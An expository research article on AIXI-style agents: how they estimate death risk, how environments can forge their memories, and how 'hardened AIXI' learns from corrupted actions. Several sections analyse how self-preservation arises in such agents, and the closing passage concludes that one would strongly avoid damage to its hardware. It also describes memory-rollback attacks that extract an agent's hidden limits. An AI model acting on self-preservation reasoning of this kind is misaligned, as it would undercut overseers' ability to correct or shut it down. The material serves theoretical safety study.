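An agent that doesn't know its environment has to estimate the risk of death from experience, and all of its experience comes from steps it survived. Martin and colleagues compare a risky environment $\mu$ with a safe version, $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, which rescales the percept probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1. The two agree on the relative chances of every percept and differ only in the chance that any percept arrives. Each survived step therefore multiplies the odds of $\mu$ against $\mu_{\text{norm}}$ by 1 minus the risk of death at that step, so the odds can never rise.

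Suppose the agent begins 90 per cent sure that it is in the risky environment, where every step carries a 10 per cent chance of death. If it survives $n$ steps, its odds of being in that environment are $9\times0.9^n$ to 1.

| Steps survived | Belief in the risky environment | Estimated chance of dying at the next step | Chance of living this long if the risky environment is real |
|---|---|---|---|
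| 0 | 90% | 9% | 100% |
| 10 | 76% | 7.6% | 35% |
| 21 | 50% | 5.0% | 11% |
| 50 | 4.4% | 0.44% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 0.002% | 0.003% |

If the risky environment is the real one, the true chance of dying is still 10 per cent in every row. The agent reasons correctly, though. If many such agents started in environments drawn according to these beliefs, about 4.4 per cent of those alive after 50 steps would be in the risky one. Only its own death could raise the agent's belief in the risk, and it can't learn from that. For AIXI itself, Martin and colleagues prove that the estimated chance of death along the path it takes tends to zero, whatever the true risk.

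AIXI may keep believing that the actions it avoids would kill it. One example has an action that is always safe and another that amounts to jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never collects evidence that jumping is safe, and its belief that jumping is dangerous doesn't change.

Both effects appear if the agent in the table can choose. Suppose climbing gives a reward of 1 per step, with a 10 per cent risk of death in the risky environment and none in the safe one, while staying on the ground gives 0.8 with no risk in either. With a discount factor of 0.9, climbing for ever is worth 0.47 in the risky environment and 1 in the safe one, so the agent climbs only if its belief in the risky environment is below 38 per cent. If that belief starts at 90 per cent, the agent stays on the ground and its belief never changes. If it starts at 30 per cent, the agent climbs, and after ten climbs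 without a fall its belief is down to 13 per cent. As with the cliff, until AIXI drops the anvil, its belief about the result depends on its starting weights and on indirect evidence, such as what anvils do to other machines.

### Other readings of the missing probability

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the agent's real chance of death. No algorithm can pick out in advance all the programs that stall, and a program may stall in an endless calculation unrelated to an anvil.

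The shortfall might instead be a defect in the predictor. If so, the natural remedy is to ignore programs that make no prediction and rescale the rest, a method that goes back to Solomonoff. Another option is to treat the shortfall as total ignorance. The agent then considers every probability distribution that assigns the missing probability to some continuation of the history, and values a policy by how it does under the worst of them. Wyeth and Hutter calculate this worst case with a Choquet integral, a form of averaging that works when probabilities don't add up to 1.

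If the lowest possible reward is zero, the worst continuation pays nothing, so ignorance and death give the same value. In the perilous environment the lowest reward is 1, and the readings come apart:

| Reading of the missing probability | Always 1 | Always 2 | Always 1, rewards lowered by 3 | Always 2, rewards lowered by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth zero | 1 | 2/3 | −2 | −1/3 |
| Total ignorance, worst case | 1 | 4/3 | −2 | −5/3 |
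| Defect, rescaled | 1 | 2 | −2 | −1 |

The agent plays safe with the original rewards only under the death reading, and lowering the rewards reverses its choice only under that reading. In this example, self-preservation and suicide both come from treating a missing percept as a reward of zero.

Wyeth and Hutter do not claim to have found the right reading, and they concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. But the worst-case value has a technical advantage, because a program can approximate it from below under fairly mild conditions. This is not generally true of the value under the death reading when rewards can be negative.

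### Stopping and malfunctioning

Even if the death reading is right, it covers only faults that stop the percepts. Suppose the anvil crushes half of a robot's memory, and the robot keeps moving but chooses badly. Percepts still arrive, so this isn't death as Martin and colleagues define it. Under all its other hypotheses, AIXI assumes that its later choices will be the best available, so it can't give this outcome a low enough value.

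Damage may be worse for an agent than death. Suppose a robot earns 1 for each letter it puts in the right envelope and −1 for each it puts in the wrong one. If damage makes it choose the wrong envelope 80 per cent of the time, it earns −0.6 per letter on average, compared with 0 if it stopped. An agent that could foresee this would rather switch itself off than keep running while damaged, but AIXI can't compare the two outcomes.

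A new percept proves that the agent has not yet stopped, and a long run of percepts is evidence against a constant risk of stopping. Neither shows that the agent's memory and choices are sound, because a damaged agent receives percepts too.

A program that stops does not describe a world that continues without the agent. In an exchange below *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger called it more a prediction that everything ends, including AIXI. This makes little difference to an agent that only maximizes reward, but it matters if the goal is to put a hundred letters into envelopes, because the letters will still be there after the agent is gone. Wyeth and Hutter let designers assign a value to histories that end, instead of automatically giving them zero, so a history that ends just after the hundredth letter could have full value. But the value depends on the history, so an agent whose memory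 falsely records the hundredth letter would also treat the task as finished.

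## When the environment can rewrite the agent's memory

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), Orseau and Ring analyze what happens when the environment can write to the agent's memory, for example by adding a memory of putting a hundredth letter in an envelope when the agent never did. The change may be accidental, such as amnesia after a car crash, or another agent may make it for its own purposes. Orseau and Ring's agents have unlimited computing power, so none of the failures comes from too little computation, and the environment cannot change the agent's program.

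### True and counterfeit histories

In AIXI's model, the environment returns only one new percept per step. Orseau and Ring let it return the entire history each time. If $m_t$ is the agent's memory at step $t$, and $o_t$ is what the environment returns after the agent acts, then

$$m_{t+1} = o_t$$

The memory starts empty. An environment that always returns the old history with the latest action and observation added behaves just as in AIXI's model. But an environment can return anything else in the same format, and the agent has no second copy to compare the returned memory with. The agents in the first half of the paper do not account for this and choose actions as AIXI does, using $m_t$ as if it were the true history.

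Orseau and Ring call a history true if it contains as many action-observation pairs as there have been interactions, and if each memory state was formed only by adding to the end of the previous one. Every other history is counterfeit, even if the environment later restores every altered entry. The agent can't check either condition directly, because it sees only its current memory.

### Checking stored actions against the policy

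The environment can't change the agent's policy, so a deterministic agent can rerun that policy on the stored observations and compare the results with the stored actions. By the paper's first theorem, if the record contains an action that the agent would not have taken at that point, the history is provably counterfeit.

Suppose an agent fills an envelope whenever it sees a letter and otherwise waits. Its record shows a letter, then a filled envelope. If a fault changes the observation to "no letter", the check fails, because the agent would not have filled an envelope without seeing a letter. If the fault also changes the action to "wait", the record passes. The record also passes if the fault changes only the colour of the letter, because the agent would have filled the envelope either way. When the check fails, the agent learns that something in the record is false, but not which entry.

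AIXI ignores this evidence because the probability of its own past choices cancels out of its rule for weighing environments. For a deterministic policy, that probability is 1 or 0, and the check is whether it is 0.

Orseau and Ring leave two cases open. If the environment can also rewrite the program, the agent's earlier actions may have come from a different program, so a mismatch no longer proves that the record is false. If the policy is random, the check may show how likely the record is to be false, but it can rarely prove it. An agent that picks between two buttons by tossing a coin is equally likely to produce any sequence of ten presses, with probability 1/1,024, so no record of them is more suspicious than another.

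Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, built the same check into learning agents for a different purpose. Before each action, their modified agent checks that it would have taken every action in its history. If it finds one it would not have taken, it repeats its first action from then on. They compare the agent to someone who suspects he is dreaming and asks how he got there. They prove that the check never changes how the agent behaves on a genuine history.

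The check was tested on two standard learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, which had to balance a pole on a moving cart. In one version of the task, the environment also penalised the agent unless it acted as it would have if all its past rewards had been zero. In the other, the agent avoided the penalty by acting as it would have with half its learning rate. The check improved the performance of both algorithms in both versions over 10,000 attempts, repeated ten times.

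This is not evidence that the check protects an agent from tampering. The environment was running copies of the agent on invented histories, and the penalties were easy to learn because a copy that froze was easy to predict. Freezing could be harmful if the tampering were real. One altered action near the start of the record would leave the agent repeating its first action until something restored the entry, so anyone able to make that change could disable the agent.

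### Rolling the memory back

The second theorem shows that a record of complicated behaviour can be faked, however long it is. The environment lets the history grow for a while, deletes the most recent part, changes the last remaining observation, and starts again.

Suppose the environment repeatedly lets the history grow by ten pairs and then deletes five. After 100 rounds, the agent has acted about 1,000 times, but its memory contains 500 pairs, and the environment has made 100 changes. The check can't detect these changes because every action left in the record came before the changed observation. The agent's next action will be a response to that observation, so it will fit the record too.

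The attack also lets the environment learn more about the agent than the agent can detect. A buyer who could do this to a negotiating agent might offer £40, see the agent refuse, remove the offer from its memory and try £45. When the agent accepts £60, it remembers only that offer, while the buyer knows the lowest price it would take.

### Agents with a reliable clock

An agent with a trustworthy watch would detect this attack, because it would find only 500 pairs in its memory after 1,000 steps. Orseau and Ring therefore ask what the environment can still do if the fake history must have the right length as well as the right actions. They give three results, which they call "statements" and support with informal arguments instead of proofs.

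The first is about the prediction-seeking agent, which is rewarded for predicting the next observation. They argue that some environment can change the agent's history infinitely often without failing either test. In a world that always shows the agent a 0, and in another that always shows it a 1, the agent makes a limited number of mistakes and then predicts perfectly. After that, its actions settle into a pattern that a program can compute.

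Let $T$ be a step by which this has happened in both worlds. A third environment shows the agent 0s for $T$ steps. It then replaces the agent's memory with the history the agent would have had in the world of 1s, switches to the history from the world of 0s at the next step, and keeps alternating. Each history has the right length and contains only actions the agent would have taken. To write these histories, the environment needs a list of the agent's first $T$ actions in each world and a rule for the rest. The list is finite, so a program containing it exists, although the argument gives no method for finding it.

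The second statement extends the result to reward-seeking agents such as AIXI. In some environments, such an agent stops exploring and settles into computable behaviour, so the same construction works. A designer could make the agent keep exploring, but to do well, the agent must still spend a growing share of its time on actions it already believes are good. If the environment can predict when the agent will take those actions, it can make its changes then.

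Encrypting the history would help only in environments that let the agent change the contents of its memory, and many do not. Orseau later told Muehlhauser (*Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, 2013) that obscuring a memory can only delay those who want to break into it.

In the third statement, the knowledge-seeking agent does better. It acts to rule out as many environments as possible, and Orseau and Ring argue that an environment can change the agent's history only finitely many times without failing a test. If a program could always predict the agent's next action, there could be two worlds that differ only in what happens after an action the agent will never take. The agent would never find out which world it was in, which contradicts an earlier proof by Orseau that it eventually does. So no program can keep predicting the agent, and an environment that can't predict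 the agent can't fill in the actions it would have taken.

Orseau and Ring point out a gap in this argument. An environment might not need to predict the agent if it could turn the genuine history into a different consistent one by a mechanical rule, such as swapping every 0 with every 1. That swap fails because the agent's first action is always the same and the swap would change it, but they do not show that every other rule fails.

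The result is also weaker than it sounds, because replacing the agent's entire past counts as one modification, the same as altering a single digit. "Finitely often" therefore allows the agent's whole past to be faked, and it sets no limit on how many times this can happen before a forgery fails. Orseau also told Muehlhauser that this version of the agent works only in deterministic environments. In other environments it may mistake noise for information and, for example, watch a detuned television for ever, which would presumably make its actions easy to predict.

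### Why random choices can help

The third theorem shows that some environments punish every deterministic agent. The environment sets the agent's memory to a state $o^0$, which carries a reward of 0, after the agent's first action and again after its second action, $a_2$. From the third step on, the environment sets the memory to $o^0$ if the agent repeats $a_2$, and to $o^1$, which carries a reward of 1, if it does anything else.

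A deterministic policy always responds to the same memory with the same action. The agent chose $a_2$ when its memory was $o^0$, so at the third step it chooses $a_2$ again, its memory goes back to $o^0$, and it earns nothing forever. An agent that picks one of two buttons by tossing a coin avoids $a_2$ half the time, so it earns 1/2 per step on average.

For a set of $|A|$ actions, the paper gives the random agent's average reward as $1/|A|$, but its own construction gives a different figure. The agent goes unrewarded only when it happens to repeat $a_2$, which has probability $1/|A|$, so its average reward is

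$$1-\frac{1}{|A|}$$

The two figures agree only when there are two actions. With ten actions, the random agent earns 0.9 per step, not the printed 0.1. The correction strengthens the theorem, because the random agent's advantage over deterministic agents grows towards 1 as the number of actions rises, instead of shrinking towards 0.

In this environment, the agent can do better than tossing a fair coin by randomizing less, and only when its memory is $o^0$. Suppose it presses left with probability 0.9 when its memory is $o^0$, and always presses right when its memory is $o^1$. There is a 90 per cent chance that $a_2$ was left. In that case the agent eventually presses right, its memory becomes $o^1$, and from then on it presses right and earns 1 at every step. If $a_2$ was right, it earns about 0.47 per step. Its long-run average over both cases is about 0.95 per step.

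The theorem also depends on the agent having no source of information except the memory that the environment controls. With a reliable clock, a deterministic agent could press left at step 2 and right at every later step, and earn 1 each time. Like a clock, randomness helps because it lets the agent act differently when its memory is the same. A random-number program that stored its state in the rewritable memory would not help, because it would produce the same action whenever the memory returned to $o^0$.

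Game theorists know this effect from problems of imperfect recall, in which a player forgets something it used to know. *Memory Issues* assumes a hostile environment, but forgetting alone is enough. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, describe a player who faces up to three identical-looking choices between continuing and stopping, and can't tell how many it has already made. Stopping at the third choice pays 10, continuing past all three pays 1, and stopping earlier pays nothing. A player who always stops gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. If the player continues with probability $p$ each time, the expected payoff is

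$$p^3+10p^2(1-p)$$

This is highest, at 1.83, when $p$ is 20/27, or about 74 per cent. An agent that remembers everything never does strictly better by randomising in a single-player problem, as Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) note in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*.

Designers sometimes want this kind of forgetting. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues mention AI systems that must delete private medical information, and agents that developers test in simulation, which works only if the agent can't tell the simulation from the real world. They also report that finding the best strategy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. In their experiments, a commercial solver that guarantees the best answer finished only on tiny problems.

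### A small memory that the environment cannot reach

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) built directly on *Memory Issues*. He thought an agent whose whole memory is open to change seems to be in a hopeless position, and he proposed giving it a small secure memory that the environment can neither read nor alter. This memory would hold secret keys, which the agent would use to attach a message authentication code to everything in its larger, vulnerable memory. The code is a short string computed from the data and the key. Anyone who changes the data without knowing the key has almost no chance of producing the matching code.

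This would catch changes that the policy check misses, such as a different colour for a letter. But with only a code, the environment could still restore an old copy of the memory together with its old, valid code. To detect that, the agent would need a counter in the secure memory, which amounts to the reliable clock. The code also can't recover the original data after a change.

Hibbard's proposal narrows the problem to the secure memory, which the agent still can't doubt. But the agent now has a reason to protect that memory, because losing the keys would make the rest of its memory untrustworthy.

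Hibbard also repeats the figure of $1/|A|$ for the random agent, and compares the third theorem to matching pennies, a game in which two players each show one side of a coin and one of them wins if the sides match. A player who can predict the other always wins, while a player who chooses at random wins half the time against anyone. In Hibbard's experiments, the players used lookup tables to learn each other's habits, and each player's table grew when it won and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one player eventually took all the resources and the other never recovered, but more frequent random choices made the contest stable.

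His own design for an agent includes an action that means "choose at random". The agent's history marks the actions it chose this way, and the environment has no access to these marks. The agent can therefore learn from experience whether being unpredictable helps.

### An agent that suspects its memory

The second half of *Memory Issues* is about an agent that knows the environment can rewrite its memory. The agent doesn't know what it has done or seen, or even how many steps it has lived through. Its memory might be the record of a long life or something the environment wrote a moment ago.

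One way to define the best behaviour for such an agent avoids the problem of the past. Before the first step, a designer compares complete policies, each of which gives a probability for every action in every memory state, and picks the one with the highest expected value:

$$\tilde\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\tilde\pi}\sum_{\nu}\rho(\nu)\,V_{\nu}^{\tilde\pi}$$

Here $\rho(\nu)$ is the starting weight of environment $\nu$, and $V_{\nu}^{\tilde\pi}$ is the value of following the policy $\tilde\pi$ in it from the beginning. The tilde means the policy can be random. Orseau and Ring regard this definition as correct but not very informative. An agent that finds itself with memory $m$ can't use the definition to work out which environment it is probably in.

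To work that out, the agent needs to know how likely each environment was to produce $m$. This is fairly simple for an agent that only watches. Orseau and Ring give each time step a weight $\gamma_t$, add up the weights of the steps at which the environment outputs $m$, and divide by the total weight $\Gamma$. An environment that always outputs $m$ gives it probability 1. An environment that runs through every possible memory once, and reaches $m$ at step $T$, gives it probability $\gamma_T/\Gamma$. Early steps have to count for more than late ones, because equal positive weights over infinitely many steps would have an infinite total.

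Once the agent can act, the calculation runs into a regress. To choose an action now, the agent has to predict what it will do at the next step, when it has a new memory $m'$. That choice will depend on which environments could have led to $m'$, which depends on the agent's earlier actions, and by then it won't know what those were. It would have to simulate itself in every past that could have ended in $m'$, and at each point in those pasts it was making the same kind of prediction about its future. AIXI avoids the regress because it takes its past as known and only has to work out the future.

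Orseau and Ring's way out is to stop asking what the agent would have done. They count every sequence of actions that any policy could have produced, and give all sequences of the same length the same weight:

$$\rho^{*}(m)=\sum_{q}w_q\sum_{t}\frac{\gamma_t}{\Gamma}\cdot\frac{N_q(m,t)}{|A|^{t}}$$

The first sum runs over environments $q$ with starting weights $w_q$, and the second over time steps. $N_q(m,t)$ is the number of action sequences of length $t$ after which environment $q$ leaves the agent with memory $m$, and $|A|^t$ is the total number of sequences of that length. If we draw an environment according to its weight, draw a time step, and choose all the actions up to that step at random, then $\rho^{*}(m)$ is the probability that the agent's memory is $m$.

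This ends the regress, but it leaves out the agent's own policy entirely, so the agent reasons about its past as if it had always chosen its actions at random. It gives a record full of actions it would never take as much weight as any other, because it can no longer compare its memory with its policy, the one check that could prove the memory false.

### A memory of ten ones

Orseau and Ring illustrate the formula with three environments in which the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. The copying environment writes the agent's actions into its memory, so after ten steps the memory is the list of ten actions. The static environment always writes the same string, whatever the agent does. The ones-printing environment ignores the actions and writes one 1 after the first step, two 1s after the second, and so on.

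Suppose the agent finds ten ones in its memory. The copying environment produces this only at step 10, and only for one of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten actions. The ones-printing environment also produces it only at step 10, but for every sequence. A static environment whose fixed string is ten ones produces it at every step. Their contributions to the probability of this memory are therefore

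$$\text{copying: } w_c\,\frac{\gamma_{10}}{\Gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{1024}\qquad \text{ones-printing: } w_p\,\frac{\gamma_{10}}{\Gamma}\qquad \text{static: } w_s$$

To turn these into beliefs, the agent needs program lengths and time weights. In this illustration, the copying and ones-printing programs are each 5 bits long, and the static program is 11 bits long because it has to specify the string. The table shows how the agent would divide its belief between the three programs under three ways of counting time steps.

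| How time steps count | Static | Ones-printing | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step has half the weight of the one before | 94% | 5.9% | 0.006% |
| Step $t$ has weight $1/(t(t+1))$ | 63% | 37% | 0.04% |
| Only the first appearance of the memory counts, with no time weights | 1.5% | 98% | 0.1% |

The leading explanations give different histories for the agent. It has acted exactly ten times if it is in the ones-printing environment, but it may have acted ten times or ten billion times if it is in the static one. The time weights, which were chosen without using any observation, determine which of these the agent believes.

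Orseau and Ring also consider making a step's weight depend on the length of the shortest program that describes its number. The static and ones-printing environments then receive about equal weight, because both explanations have to describe the number ten. The static program needs it to produce a string of ten ones, and the ones-printing explanation needs it to single out step ten. They also mention the rule in the table's last row, but are not sure that it reflects the probability of a memory state in general.

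The copying environment, the only one of the three in which the memory is an accurate record, gets a low probability in every row, mainly because the agent averages over action sequences. If the agent knew that its policy always chooses 1, the factor of 1/1,024 would disappear, and in the first row its belief in the copying environment would rise from 0.006 per cent to 5.6 per cent. If it knew that it never chooses 1, it could rule that environment out.

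If the memory is instead ten random digits, the ones-printing environment can't produce it. A static program has to contain all ten digits, so assume that it is now 15 bits long. With weights that halve at each step, the static environment is still 1,024 times as likely as the copying one, because it produces the memory at every step, while the copying one produces it only at step 10. If only the first appearance counts, the two are equally likely.

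### Why there may be no standard answer

The formula for $\rho^{*}(m)$ therefore depends on several choices that the agent's evidence can't settle: how to weight time steps, whether a memory that occurs often counts more than one that occurs once, and what to assume about the agent's past actions. It also depends on the programming language, as AIXI does. Orseau and Ring propose their formula as perhaps the best hope for a problem that may be intractable, but they suspect the deepest lesson of their work is that there is no perfect, canonical way to assign these probabilities.

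Philosophers have long disputed a question of the same kind, the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads they wake her once, and if it lands tails they wake her twice, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? Thirders answer 1/3, because one of the three possible wakings follows heads. Halvers answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and she always expected to wake.

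Orseau and Ring's method can give either answer. It gives 1/3 if each waking is one time step and all wakings have equal weight, and 1/2 if only the first appearance of a memory counts. If the weights halve at each step, heads gets a total weight of 1/2 and tails gets 1/2 + 1/4, so the probability of heads is 2/5, which neither side defends.

Thirders and halvers can disagree about the probability and still agree about what to do. In the 2023 paper, Tewolde and colleagues describe two rules for belief, one generalising the thirders' answer and the other the halvers', and pair each with a rule for decisions. Under the first pairing, the agent asks whether it would gain by changing its action on this one occasion, and under the second, whether it would gain by changing its action on every occasion that looks the same. A strategy that is best when chosen in advance passes both tests, although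 other strategies may pass them too.

The agent that counted envelopes could give a definite probability of a memory fault because its designer had told it when the fault could happen, how it would change the record and how often. An agent that has to allow for every environment and every possible past can't give a definite probability until someone chooses the conventions, and the table shows that different conventions can change its belief in the same explanation from 94 per cent to 1.5 per cent. Measurements of two agents' self-doubt are therefore comparable only if both agents use the same conventions.

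To decide how often an agent should recount its envelopes, designers could instead write down several complete policies, including some that choose at random, and compare how each would perform under the kinds of memory fault they expect. They would still have to judge how likely each fault is, but not how strongly the agent should doubt its memory at any particular moment.

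## When the agent's chosen actions are altered

A fault can leave an agent's memory intact and still change what the agent does. Suppose a robot is cleaning up the site of a nuclear accident, and radiation in some rooms flips bits in its circuits, making it do things it did not choose. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, credits this example to Samuel Alexander and predicts that ordinary AIXI would never learn to avoid those rooms. It would keep going back in, each time planning to behave properly.

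### Why AIXI goes back into the room

AIXI predicts its percepts, but it plans its actions and assumes it will carry them out. As Wyeth puts it, "deliberation crowds out prediction" for AIXI. If it knocked over a drum of waste yesterday, it learns that knocking over drums is bad and plans not to do it today, but it can't learn that it tends to knock over drums in that room.

An older puzzle by Nate Soares, Heating Up, was meant to show a similar failure. An agent can take one prize from a box, or crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking it requires a very long calculation, and a thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. Soares argued that AIXI can't solve this because it doesn't understand that its thinking happens on hardware. Wyeth finds the example weak because an approximation of AIXI can learn from experience which calculations are followed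 by heat, if it controls which ones its hardware runs. He suggests a harder version, in which the heat causes the hardware to make decisions that the agent did not intend and that AIXI would not learn to predict.

AIXI can cope with faults that occur after it chooses an action, such as a crossed cable that moves the robot's left arm whenever AIXI chooses to move the right arm. But if radiation strikes the circuit that makes the choice, the record contains the altered action. That action matches what the camera shows, so AIXI sees no discrepancy to explain.

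### Two ways to continue after a wrong action

AIXI's basic definition doesn't specify what the agent should do after an action it would not have chosen. AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest expected reward from the first step onwards, and an agent that follows this policy without faults never takes such an action. Wyeth and Hutter note that the policy may therefore depart from the usual formula after one. Alexander and colleagues call two agents "traditionally equivalent" if they act alike on every history they can produce, because no ordinary environment can distinguish them. Such agents may still act differently after discovering that they have just done something they would never do.

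Wyeth and Hutter came to this question through the anvil problem. They disagreed for some time about whether AIXI could learn from electrodes in its brain that its thinking is physical, until they noticed they were using different definitions of AIXI for these histories.

Under one definition, AIXI accepts the stored actions and chooses the best next action from there. This is the formula used so far, and the agent that follows it is called plain AIXI below. Wyeth compares it to someone who watches a friend play a video game badly and then takes over the controller. The friend's mistakes show how the game responds to each button, but not how well the new player will do.

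Plain AIXI is the better design when someone else really did choose the actions. Kim and Lee cite a result that Hutter proved in 2002: if any policy can learn to act optimally from a history that another policy produced, AIXI can too. Their own agent, AIQI, can't always do this. It directly predicts how much reward will follow each action, without modeling its environment. Suppose a trainee drives the robot for a month, and always enters the room with the most waste and then spills it. AIQI would learn that entering that room leads to low reward. AIXI would learn that the room contains a lot of waste and that spilling it is bad, so it would go in and clean up properly. AIXI's conclusion would be right if the trainee caused the spills, but not if radiation did.

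The other definition is one that Wyeth and Hutter devised. Wyeth now calls the result hardened AIXI, after the radiation hardening of electronics. The agent ignores its stored actions and keeps only its stored percepts. It works out what it would have done at the first step, adds the percept it stored for that step, works out what it would have done at the second step, and continues up to the present. If $\pi$ is AIXI's policy, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, the recalculated actions are

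$$a^*_t=\pi(a^*_1e_1\ldots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

Hardened AIXI takes the action $a^*_t$ regardless of the past actions in its record. At step 1,000, it must compute about 1,000 choices instead of one.

Storing each choice as the agent makes it might be simpler, and would work for the crossed cable. But if radiation has altered the choosing circuit, the correct choice was never made, so it could not have been stored. The agent can only find it by running the policy again later, outside the room.

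The agent in Alexander and colleagues' paper freezes when its record contains an action it would not have taken. Hardened AIXI continues and attributes the mismatch to the world having altered its choice.

Wyeth thinks people may resemble hardened AIXI more than plain AIXI. People see their hands move and hear themselves speak, but these are percepts. The choices behind them are harder to locate, because in some psychological experiments researchers can predict a decision before the person is aware of making it. Perhaps memory stores only the perceived results, and people infer their choices from these afterwards. Wyeth admits this argument is far from rigorous.

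### Moving the fault into the environment

Wyeth describes the fault with a corruption function, $f$. If the agent chooses $a_t$, $f(a'_t\mid a_t,h'_{<t})$ is the probability that the action carried out is $a'_t$. The history $h'_{<t}$ contains the earlier percepts and the actions actually carried out, so the fault can depend on where the agent is and what has happened to it.

In the following example, the robot chooses a room each hour and then turns left or right. Turning left earns 1 in the hot room, where it brings the robot's scoop to the waste, and 0.8 in the storeroom. Turning right earns 0 in both rooms. Radiation in the hot room swaps left and right with probability 0.3, so $f(\text{right}\mid\text{left})=0.3$ and $f(\text{left}\mid\text{left})=0.7$ there. Nothing interferes with the robot's actions in the storeroom.

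There are two ways to describe this situation. One treats the fault as part of the agent. The robot then follows a corrupted policy, written $f\circ\pi$, which first chooses an action and then possibly changes it:

$$(f\circ\pi)(a'_t\mid h'_{<t})=\sum_{a_t}f(a'_t\mid a_t,h'_{<t})\,\pi(a_t\mid h'_{<t})$$

If the robot always chooses left in the hot room, its corrupted policy is to turn left 70 per cent of the time and right 30 per cent.

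The other description treats the fault as part of the world. The agent's choices go into an extended environment, $\mu_f$, which may change them before passing them to the original environment $\mu$:

$$\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a'_{1:t})\prod_{i=1}^{t}f(a'_i\mid a_i,h'_{<i})$$

The sum runs over every sequence of actions that might have been carried out. In the extended environment, choosing left in the hot room earns 1 with probability 0.7, and choosing right earns 1 with probability 0.3. (Alexander and colleagues use the term "extended environment" for something else, an environment that can run copies of the agent.)

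Wyeth's theorem shows that hardened AIXI makes the two descriptions equivalent. If $\pi_H$ is its policy, then for every sequence of percepts

$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu^{f\circ\pi_H}(a'_1e_1\ldots a'_te_t)=\mu_f(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a^*_{1:t})$$

The left side is the probability that hardened AIXI receives these percepts while the fault alters its actions. The right side is the probability that plain AIXI receives them in an extended environment that alters its actions while its machinery works.

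The proof starts with one sequence of executed actions. The joint probability of these actions and the percepts is the probability that $\mu$ returns those percepts, multiplied at each step by the probability that the corrupted policy executes that step's action. The corrupted policy sums over every action the agent might have chosen. Hardened AIXI's choice depends only on the percepts, so it chooses $a^*_i$ with probability 1. The only term left in the sum at each step is therefore the probability that the fault turns $a^*_i$ into the executed action. Summing over all sequences of executed actions then gives the definition of $\mu_f$ with $a^*$ as the agent's choices. Plain AIXI chooses exactly these actions in the extended environment, because no fault affects its record there.

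The proof fails for plain AIXI in the original environment, because its choice at each step also depends on the executed actions in its record. To see the difference in the example, suppose the robot knows everything except whether its turns are reliable in the hot room. It thinks it equally likely that turns there always work and that 30 per cent of them go the wrong way. It therefore expects 0.85 per hour from choosing left in the hot room, more than the storeroom's 0.8, so both versions of AIXI go in. The first two turns succeed, and the radiation swaps the third.

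| Hour | Turn carried out | Reward | Plain AIXI's belief that turns always work | Hardened AIXI's belief that turns always work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | – | – | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | left | 1 | 59% | 59% |
| 2 | left | 1 | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | right | 0 | 74% | 0% |

Plain AIXI's record shows that it turned right and earned nothing, which is what a reliable right turn should earn. The swap therefore makes it more confident that turns are reliable. It expects 0.92 per hour from the hot room and goes back in. Every later swap strengthens this mistake, and AIXI never finds out why it earns only 0.7 per hour on average.

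Hardened AIXI infers that it would have chosen left in the third hour. If turns always worked, it would have received a reward of 1. It didn't, so it concludes that turns sometimes fail. It now expects a reward of 0.7 from the hot room and moves to the storeroom.

The probability of receiving the rewards 1, 1 and 0 over three hours is the same on both sides of the theorem. Only the sequence left, left, right earns these rewards, and its probability is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.147. In the extended environment, choosing left three times produces the same rewards with the same probability.

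If the radiation swapped 90 per cent of the turns, hardened AIXI could learn to choose a right turn in the hot room and earn 0.9 per hour. Wyeth notes that his later self-reflective AIXI, which predicts its own behaviour, would not do this, because it selects the action it wants carried out.

Hardened AIXI receives each sequence of percepts with the same probability as plain AIXI in the extended environment, so it earns the same expected reward. Wyeth concludes that hardened AIXI handles computable action corruption optimally. "Optimally" has the same limited meaning here as it does for AIXI. The equation holds for any deterministic policy, so a robot that always turns left will still turn left if it recalculates its actions. The benefit comes from AIXI's ability to learn about environments that interfere with its choices.

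### Learning from harmless tampering

In the example, the robot learns that its choices sometimes fail, but it can't tell why from its rewards. The radiation might be swapping its turns, or waste might be missing from the drum 30 per cent of the time. A camera pointed at the robot's wheels would let it tell which. Wyeth therefore adds the condition that the percepts include an image of the action carried out. Hardened AIXI can then compare what it sees itself do with what it would have chosen.

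Engineers can teach the agent that its hardware matters by altering its actions. Before giving it powerful tools, they let it learn about the physical world, and they interfere with its circuits in small, reversible ways. The agent observes that its visible actions differ from its recalculated ones in a pattern that follows from physics.

AIXI's preference for short programs then favours a physical explanation. Suppose that a program which lists each act of tampering separately needs 5 bits for each one. Another program uses the physics that AIXI has already learned and adds a 60-bit description of the wire that carries its choices to the robot's arm. The two are equally long after 12 acts of tampering. After 20, the list is 40 bits longer, so AIXI considers the physical explanation about a trillion times likelier. (These program lengths are invented.)

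The physical explanation also applies to events the engineers never tried. If a magnet near the wire changes AIXI's action on one turn, an anvil that crushes the wire will probably stop AIXI's choices from having any effect, perhaps for ever. AIXI's hypothesis class already contains such worlds. In a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, V_V described programs that, after a certain action, ignore everything AIXI does and hand control to a simulated agent, which that action may have damaged. Hardened AIXI has evidence for such programs, so it would have a strong reason to keep the anvil away from its hardware.

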